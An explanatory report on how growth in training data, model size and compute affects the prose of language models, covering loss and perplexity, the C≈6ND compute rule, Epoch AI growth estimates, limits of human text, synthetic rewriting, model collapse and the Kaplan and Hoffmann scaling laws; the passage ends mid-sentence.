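# Training at scale and the quality of machine-written prose: what growth in data and model size implies for the next language models

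## How language models are trained and how their prose is judged

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To write, it picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers have trained successive models on more text with more computation, and the prose has sometimes improved sharply from one release to the next. How much better will the next model write if its developer trains it on several times more text with several times more computation?

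A model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth, predictable curve as its developer adds data, size and computation. This error does not measure writing quality, however, and individual tasks do not share a common curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. Evidence is needed to determine whether writing quality improves as steadily as average prediction does, or levels off or declines as performance on some tasks does.

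### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

For simplicity, each word and the full stop in the sentence "The kettle began to whistle." can be treated as one token. In training, the model receives "The" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the models of Kaplan and colleagues. The actual next token is "kettle". The model then receives "The kettle" and predicts the next token, and so on up to the full stop.

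| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Surprise (minus the natural logarithm of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| began | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| whistle | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The surprise is large for "kettle", because hundreds of nouns could follow "The", and small for "to", because little else is likely after "began". The average surprise, here 2.46 nats, is called the loss. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here about 11.7, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among roughly twelve tokens.

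Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps that make the actual tokens more probable. If further training raised the probability of "whistle" to 0.40 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 2.32 and the perplexity to 10.2. Developers measure both on text kept out of training, because a model could score well on its training text by memorizing it. Both figures also depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, so researchers comparing models with different vocabularies often divide the total surprise by the number of bytes rather than the number of tokens.

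*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for its predecessor, GPT-2. Loss therefore fell from 3.58 to 3.02 nats, which means that GPT-3 gave the actual text about 1.75 times as much probability at each step, on average.

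A reader can't tell from those two numbers what changed in the writing. Loss counts every token equally, and Brown and colleagues noted as a limitation that the training objective doesn't give more weight to the predictions that matter most. In the example above, raising "kettle" from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the loss by exactly as much as raising "whistle" from 0.20 to 0.40. Because loss is an average, two models can also reach the same loss, as Hu and colleagues note, with quite different spreads of surprise over the tokens, and perhaps with different abilities.

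### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, and C is the training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations. The usual unit for C is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Kaplan and colleagues tied the three together with a rule that is still in general use:

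C ≈ 6ND

*CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-generating model, shows where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the computer performs 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. To learn from the error, it works backwards through the model and computes how the loss would change with each parameter and with each layer's inputs. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, so it adds 4.

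GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would take ten years to do that many.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones in the passage. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it typically took less than a tenth of the total computation in the models they were comparing. Applied to GPT-3's dimensions and its window of 2,048 tokens, the attention formula in *CWM* gives less than 2 percent of the computation for the parameters. But the computation for attention per token grows with the length of the passage. In a model of GPT-3's shape with ordinary attention, it would overtake the computation for the parameters at a window of about 150,000 tokens, so the rule can be far too low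 when a developer trains on very long documents.

A second complication is that many recent models do not use all their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer contain many parallel sub-networks called "experts", and a gating function sends each token to a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. Each layer has eight experts and picks two. The two totals imply that one-eighth of the expert parameters is about 5.7 billion, and that every token also uses about 1.7 billion parameters outside the experts.

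*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compute depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory needed to run the model depends on the total. The N in the compute rule must therefore be the active count. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, uses the active count and adds a correction for the overhead of routing. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report all the necessary figures for two recent Chinese models. The last column applies the rule to their pretraining.

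| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

MiniMax-M2 activates about one-eighteenth as many parameters per token as GPT-3 did, yet its training took over five times the compute because it processed nearly a hundred times as many tokens. Using its total parameter count in the formula would overestimate the compute more than twentyfold. A model's total parameter count can also mislead when it includes lookup tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in such tables, indexed by runs of two to four tokens. Each token uses only a few dozen short rows, so the tables add many parameters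 but very little arithmetic.

### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. The developer selects that text, so adding data also means choosing which prose the model will imitate. About 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix was filtered web text, and the rest came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, books and Wikipedia. OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out web documents that resembled its better sources. It also repeated some sources, including Wikipedia, which GPT-3 went through 3.4 times, but used less than half of the filtered web collection.

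Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions appear on the web. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI first made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. The company trained each specialist on selected examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the higher-graded answers more likely. Finally, the company trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that model had produced.

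If a reader prefers an essay by DeepSeek-V4 to one by an earlier DeepSeek model, the preference does not show whether pretraining or post-training improved the prose, because both changed between the releases. V4 had a different attention mechanism, different connections between its layers, a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and its own post-training. Its essay could be better because the base model had a firmer command of language or because post-training had taught the model what graders like in an essay. Even a gain from pretraining need not come from size. DeepSeek-AI reports that the base version of V4-Flash, its smaller V4 model, beat the base version of V3.2 on most of its internal benchmarks with fewer active parameters.

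In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of post-training by comparing base models with post-trained versions of the same models. They had both versions continue openings from human-written fiction, news, opinion pieces, student essays and scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations within 20 percent of the length of the human original. In all five kinds of writing, the base models' continuations shared longer runs of words with a large collection of human text than the post-trained models' did. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI-text detectors they tried, flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained continuations as machine-written and 9.2 percent of the base ones.

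Because the two models in each pair share their pretraining, the difference must come from what happened afterwards. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the experimenters discarded degenerate output from the base models before comparing the two. The detectors measured style, and a text in a recognizable machine style may still be clearer or more useful than one without it.

### What "better prose" can mean

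Claims that a new model "writes better" run together at least five qualities.

The most basic quality of prose is fluency, which means grammatical sentences that read naturally. Loss probably tracks fluency most closely, because grammar and idiom govern so many of the tokens in ordinary prose. Coherence over a long text is harder. A story or a report has to keep its facts consistent, avoid repeating itself and reach a conclusion, and a model can predict each next word well while failing at all of this. Brown and colleagues rated the overall quality of GPT-3's text as high, but found that over long passages it repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence.

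The same model, GPT-3, also did well by a third standard, passing as human. Readers had difficulty telling its news articles of about 200 words from articles by journalists, and the larger the model, the harder they found it. But an argument has little room to wander in an article that short, so OpenAI could learn little from this test about how GPT-3 would manage a chapter.

Readers' preference is a separate measure, because a reader may recognize a text as machine-written and still like it better. Developers select post-training data partly for what raters prefer, which tends to be polished, orderly prose. Anand and colleagues found that post-training moved text away from human style, so it can plausibly make readers like a model's text more while making the text less likely to pass as human. Post-training can also narrow the range of a model's styles, which researchers call mode collapse.

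The fifth quality is originality or, more broadly, literary merit, and here low perplexity can be a bad sign. Perplexity on human text shows how well a model predicts human writing, but researchers can also measure how predictable a finished text is to a model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports such a comparison, using stories that people and five models wrote for the same sequences of film images. The human stories were substantially less predictable than the machine ones to every model used for the measurement. They also had the highest overall score for coherence, so disorder alone does not explain their unpredictability. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, and surprise alone does not make a story good, but the result shows why a developer cannot infer literary merit from a loss curve.

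A model can gain on one of these qualities and lose on another, but whether there appears to be a trade-off can depend on who is scoring. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared stories that models wrote from complete instructions with stories they wrote when the instructions arrived piece by piece. Complete instructions produced better structure and coherence, by 0.48 points in automated scoring and 0.53 in human ratings. On originality, the automated scores leaned towards piecemeal instructions, by 0.08 points overall and by 0.36 among pairs of stories that had followed their instructions equally well. Human raters did not confirm this trade-off. They leaned towards complete instructions on originality too, by 0.19 points, though the margin of error just included zero.

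Automated scoring usually uses a second language model as the judge. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one such judge with human raters on stories by people and by several models. The human raters saw almost no difference in originality, with average scores of 3.13 for the human stories and 3.18 for the machine ones. The judge model gave the human stories 4.68 and every machine story a perfect 5. It also gave every model's stories full marks on several other qualities. If the next generation of models wrote more original fiction, that judge could not score it any higher.

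## How fast training data, model size and compute have grown

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a collection of about 11 billion tokens. In 2026 DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many. Whether growth like this can continue depends on how much more text and how many more chips developers can find.

### Model inputs from 2019 to 2026

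Most of the public figures come from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Even these developers don't always publish everything. Mistral (2025) gives the size of Mistral Large 3, since replaced by Mistral Large 4, but the European Open Source AI Index has no information about the model's pretraining data.

In the table below, the figures for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4 come from their developers. Most of the others come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch's list doesn't separate developers' reported values from Epoch's own estimates, so all its compute figures are best treated as estimates. An asterisk marks a value calculated from the rest of the row using the rule C ≈ 6ND.

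| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, in FLOP | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 11 billion (size of the collection) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ * | Brown and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | about 70 billion * | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
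| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion active of 671 billion | 15 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 22 billion active of 235 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 30 billion active * | 16 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion active of 675 billion | not published | unknown | Mistral |
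| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion active of 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ * | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion active of 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ * | *DeepSeek-V4* |

GPT-2 doesn't fit the rule. Its parameters and 11 billion tokens would give about 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a nineteenth of the compute Epoch lists. This is probably because Epoch counts each piece of text once, however often the model is trained on it. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* gives this definition. Epoch's figures imply that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the full collection about nineteen times.

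Token length also differs between models. *Motif 3* (2026) lets a single token span several words, and calculates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers it compares.

Since GPT-3, developers have put much of their growing compute into training on more data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 110 times as many tokens in training as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many parameters per token. Among open-weight models, neither training tokens nor compute has grown much lately. Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, used 36 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek-AI used for V4-Pro. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took nearly four times the compute of V4-Pro. Some developers use far less text. SK Telecom reports in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) that it trained a model with 519 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens.

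One entry in Epoch's list is far higher, at 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, is listed at 23 trillion. Such a wide gap between the two is odd, and forecasters shouldn't rely on the larger figure.

Models have also improved more than their raw inputs suggest, because developers now get more out of each parameter. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that the model's base version performs on par with V4-Pro's while activating far fewer parameters, and attributes part of the gain to better selection of pretraining text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with only 23 billion active parameters that ranks first or second among open-weight models on most of its coding and agent benchmarks.

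Model size still seems to matter for factual knowledge. V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, but on a test of short factual questions, the base version of Pro scored 55.2 and that of Flash 30.1. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were closer, at 90.1 and 88.7. A larger model might therefore get fewer dates wrong in a report without writing noticeably better sentences.

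### Epoch AI's growth rates

Epoch estimates that language-model datasets grow 3.7 times a year. The table shows the same rate from GPT-2 to Qwen3, a roughly 3,300-fold increase in a little over six years. But much of that growth came early, and the average since GPT-3 is about 2.6 times a year. DeepSeek-AI went from 15 trillion tokens for V3 to 33 trillion for V4-Pro in about a year and a half, or 1.7 times a year. Applying the 3.7 rate to the next model assumes that growth will return to its earlier pace.

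Epoch AI estimated how fast training compute has grown using data up to May 2024 on language models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they were released. It plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, where constant yearly growth makes a straight line, and fitted a line with one bend, choosing the bend date that best matched the data. The bend fell in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3. After that, compute grew by a factor of 5.0 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Growth had been faster before the bend, probably because language models started small and were catching up with the largest models in other fields of AI.

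The result depends somewhat on the shape of the fitted curve. When Epoch allowed the line to jump at the point where its slope changes, the fit was about as good and the estimated later growth rate was 6.7.

Epoch also projected training compute forward from GPT-3, assuming growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The projection for the largest model in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, is 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023 the projection is 4 to 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10²⁵. These matches are weaker evidence than they look because both models were in the data used to calculate the growth rate. According to Epoch, a forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between growth rates of about 3 and 7 times a year.

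More recent estimates have hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth at 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, though it now covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest. A 2026 summary by Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI finds a similar pace for AI models generally, whose compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

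| Yearly growth | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets, 3.7 times | 1.9 times | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| Compute, low end, 4 times | 2.0 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Compute, central value, 5 times | 2.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| Compute, high end, 6 times | 2.4 times | 6 times | 36 times |

These multiples are small compared with the old steps between GPT models. Each model used to be roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. A developer that follows this trend and releases a model every six months can give each one only about twice the compute of the last. Not every release follows the trend. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for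 GPT-4.5.

### What closed laboratories no longer publish

The companies with the largest models mostly don't publish parameter or token counts. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its 2026 flagship to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", a description with no figures that a forecaster could use. Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but their figures for the closed frontier models of 2026 are informal and uncertain.

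The largest known training run in Epoch's 2026 summary is still that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from there, some developer would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by autumn 2026. That may well have happened, but there is less evidence for the fivefold rate after 2025.

Epoch AI still expects the number of very large models to rise quickly. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in its database to pass 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and Epoch extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The projection covers only models that developers announce and whose compute Epoch can estimate, so if developers become more secretive, the recorded number could fall short even if they train as many models as projected.

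### How much human text is left

Developers can buy more chips, but the supply of human writing is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too low in quality to train on and accounts for training on the rest several times.

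The estimate of when this stock of text will run out combines two projections of dataset size. One extends the historical growth, and the other is based on how much text a developer would need to make good use of projected compute. The combined projection is that models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 80 percent confidence.

How long the stock of text lasts depends heavily on how developers divide their compute between model size and data. Many train a smaller model on more text than would give the best performance for the training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining, and estimate that Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of ten. If developers overtrain by a factor of five, the stock lasts until 2027, whereas a factor of one hundred would have used it up by 2025.

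The group's first forecast, in 2022, was too pessimistic. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that models would use all of it by 2024. That year Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16 trillion tokens, though not all of them would have met the 2022 definition of high quality. In its 2024 forecast, the group moved the date for using up high-quality text to 2028.

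Two findings by other researchers account for most of the revision. The 2022 estimate had assumed that high-quality data was about half web text and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could train models better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Researchers also found that models tolerate several passes through the same text, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these corrections raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to 100 to 250 trillion. A future correction could raise it again, but not through these two gains, because developers already filter web text heavily and repeat their better sources.

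The disclosed token counts allow a rough check on the dates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. If training sets grew from there by 3.7 times a year, they would reach the low estimate of 100 trillion within a year and 300 trillion in about 20 months, early in 2028. At DeepSeek-AI's recent pace of 1.7 times a year, the 300 trillion would last until about 2030, or longer if models generated part of the new training text, since that text doesn't draw on the human stock.

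After the text ran out, developers could still make progress by enlarging the model while keeping the dataset at 300 trillion tokens. In a simple calculation, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could deliver up to another hundredfold increase in well-allocated compute before the gains levelled off.

### Repeated and rewritten text

The easiest way to get more out of a dataset is to train on it more than once. Villalobos and colleagues rely on a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that several passes through the same data did little harm. If repetition makes a dataset worth two to five times its size, it covers 6 to 15 months of dataset growth at 3.7 times a year. The 300 trillion estimate already includes this gain, so adding it again would count it twice.

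A developer can also have a language model rewrite existing text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained small models of 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each. In the standard setup, half the tokens were original web pages and half were pages that another model had rewritten in a particular form. They averaged each model's scores on twelve benchmarks. The first two rows below are for models trained on web text alone.

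| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ, the web pages used as the source | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best of the web collections tested | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half continuations in the style of the page | 13.73 |
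| Half paraphrased in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half summaries | 13.01 |

All the rewritten mixtures here did better than the source pages alone, but only the more structured forms beat DCLM. The two best, mathematics problems and tables, look least like continuous prose. Paraphrases and summaries, which read like ordinary writing, scored below the best untouched web text. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning and mathematics, but not essay or story writing. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that rewriting can make text more useful for training, but almost none about how training on rewritten text affects a model's prose.

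The experiment also held the number of tokens fixed at 21 billion, so it can't settle whether a model still learns anything from the tenth rewriting of a page, which a developer needs to know before going beyond 300 trillion tokens.

Cost is unlikely to stop developers from rewriting training data, because small rewriting models seem to work as well as large ones. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.31, and one from the same family with 27 billion gave 14.76. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a larger model, with 6.2 billion parameters, the two rewriters again gave similar scores, 16.85 and 16.69. The benefit seems to come from changing the form of the information, since a more capable rewriter did not raise the score. Developers already rewrite data at scale. Niklaus and colleagues cite one project that rewrote two trillion tokens, and they released 486 billion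 tokens of their own.

### Model collapse

A model that learns from the output of earlier models may lose the less common parts of the language, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose an expression occurs once in every 10,000 sentences of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 10,000 sentences. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case a successor trained only on those sentences has no example of it. Over repeated rounds, rare words and constructions drop out and the writing becomes more uniform. Readers would probably notice this first in fiction, since the human stories were already much less predictable than the machine ones in the comparison of stories written for film images.

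The example assumes that each model learns only from the one before it, which isn't how developers train models. As long as human text stays in the mixture, the rare expression does too. The results of Niklaus and colleagues are consistent with this, because their models improved when half the training text was machine-generated. However, they tested only one round of generation, and a model could write in a narrower style without scoring lower on any of their benchmarks.

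Developers also try to keep unwanted machine text out of their training data. For V4, DeepSeek-AI removed automatically generated and templated pages from its web data, citing the risk of model collapse. Such filters can catch mass-produced pages but are less likely to catch a single article that someone wrote with the help of a chatbot.

Text that developers generate on purpose could have a milder effect than model collapse. Niklaus and colleagues used post-trained models to rewrite text, and these models write in the recognizable machine style that Anand and colleagues traced to post-training. If rewritten text takes up a growing share of pretraining data, base models may pick up the same style.

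### Growth over the next two years

Spending has driven most of the growth in compute. By Epoch's figures, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together, these would increase compute 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. To stay on the trend, developers have to keep increasing their budgets 3.5-fold each year.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These figures include the computing needed to serve customers as well as training runs.

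The supply of chips grows more slowly. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a company's compute can grow faster than that only if the company takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it has some room to do this. But if OpenAI's compute grew fivefold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, and it would need all the AI compute in the world by about the end of 2028.

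Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI reports in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that the computing power devoted to frontier runs grows only about 2.4 times a year. If runs stopped lengthening, total compute would grow at roughly that rate, or about 6 times in two years instead of 25. In November 2026, Epoch thought the present trends would probably continue through 2030.

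The largest models could therefore plausibly use 2.4 to 5 times as much compute after one year and 6 to 25 times as much after two. At the slower and faster rates, training data would grow to between 1.7 and 3.7 times its current size after one year and between 3 and 14 times after two. Starting from 33 trillion tokens, the top of the two-year range would be about 450 trillion, or about 1.5 times the central estimate of all usable human text. Without generated text, training data could grow to only about 9 times its current size.

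The rule C ≈ 6ND then limits the growth in model size. With 25 times the compute and 9 times the tokens, a developer could train a model with almost 3 times as many active parameters. With 6 times the compute and 3 times the tokens, the model could have twice as many. Both calculations assume that all the new compute goes into pretraining. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training budgets once the company had worked out how to scale up post-training, so part of the increase may go into reinforcement learning instead. In that case, a model with 25 times the compute might be trained on only a few times as much human writing as its predecessor.

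## What scaling laws predict about text

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and compute. Researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their losses and extend it to models that nobody has trained yet. If the largest models use 6 to 25 times more compute in two years, the formula can predict their loss. It is harder to work out how much of that improvement a reader would notice, but Epoch AI has tried to estimate this with the same mathematics.

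### Kaplan's law and Hoffmann's law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two factors weren't limiting. This means that every tenfold increase in a given factor cut the loss by the same percentage.

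| What increases tenfold | Exponent | The loss falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84 percent of its earlier value |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 80 percent |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 89 percent |

The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network had little effect. The loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with the loss on the web pages used for training, so the gain wasn't limited to one kind of writing. But most of the models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 700 words, so these losses don't measure coherence over longer texts.

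Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that developers should use most of any additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model should have 5.4 times as many parameters but train on only 1.9 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but their developers trained all four on about 300 billion tokens.

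In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) recommended a different split of compute between model size and data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split by three methods. The first took the lowest loss at each level of compute from a large set of training curves. The second fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes at each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Both methods showed that size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The third method, which fitted a formula for the loss, gave a similar result but favored data more. The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from this work.

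Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for a fixed length of about 130 billion tokens and measured the loss for shorter training partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than they would have been in runs planned to end at that point, so short training looked less effective than it is. The distortion is largest for small budgets, where it makes small models trained for longer look best. As a result, the ideal model size seems to rise too fast as budgets grow. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference, but only for models trained until their loss stopped improving.

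Kaplan's group also studied smaller models than Hoffmann's. Many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. The best model size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows, even on logarithmic scales, so forecasts from very small models differ from those from larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that their own line may still overestimate the best size for very large amounts of compute.

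Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, whereas Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference of about 0.08 nats. Chinchilla also did better on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. Some of this lead could come from test passages that were also in Chinchilla's larger training set, and the two models used different optimizers. But Chinchilla also answered 67.6 percent of MMLU exam questions correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent, and the researchers were less worried about this overlap there.

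Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model, which is why many developers train on more tokens per parameter than that.

### The formula for loss

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the final loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

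L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor that gives the exact probability of every next token in human writing. Even this predictor would have some loss, because many different words can follow a word like "The". The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays the same.

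The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table uses these values for a model of Chinchilla's size and for one with ten times the compute, with the increase split evenly between parameters and tokens.

| Part of the loss, in nats | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.056 |
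| B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.072 nats, so the model gives the actual next token about 7 percent more probability on average. The drop is small relative to the total loss because most of that loss is E, which no model can remove. The excess loss, which training can reduce, falls from 0.247 to 0.175, or by almost 30 percent.

Kaplan's law had no E, the loss that remains however much the model and data grow. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off above zero, but saw no sign of it in their data. Their formula for the joint effect of model size and data puts both quantities inside one bracket, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. Hoffmann's formula adds a separate term for each, so doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

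### The re-fit of 2024

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that Hoffmann's constants don't fit Hoffmann's own data well. They didn't have the original results, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart, where each point's position shows a model's size and compute and its color shows the loss. They then refitted the same formula to these points.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-fit | Standard error of the re-fit |
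|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

A mistake in the original fitting procedure explains much of the difference. The program searched for the constants that minimized the total error, but Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them. The resulting values were so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed this. The early stop also produced implausibly narrow margins of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. A smaller problem is that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

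The two sets of constants give different advice about how to spend ten times Chinchilla's compute:

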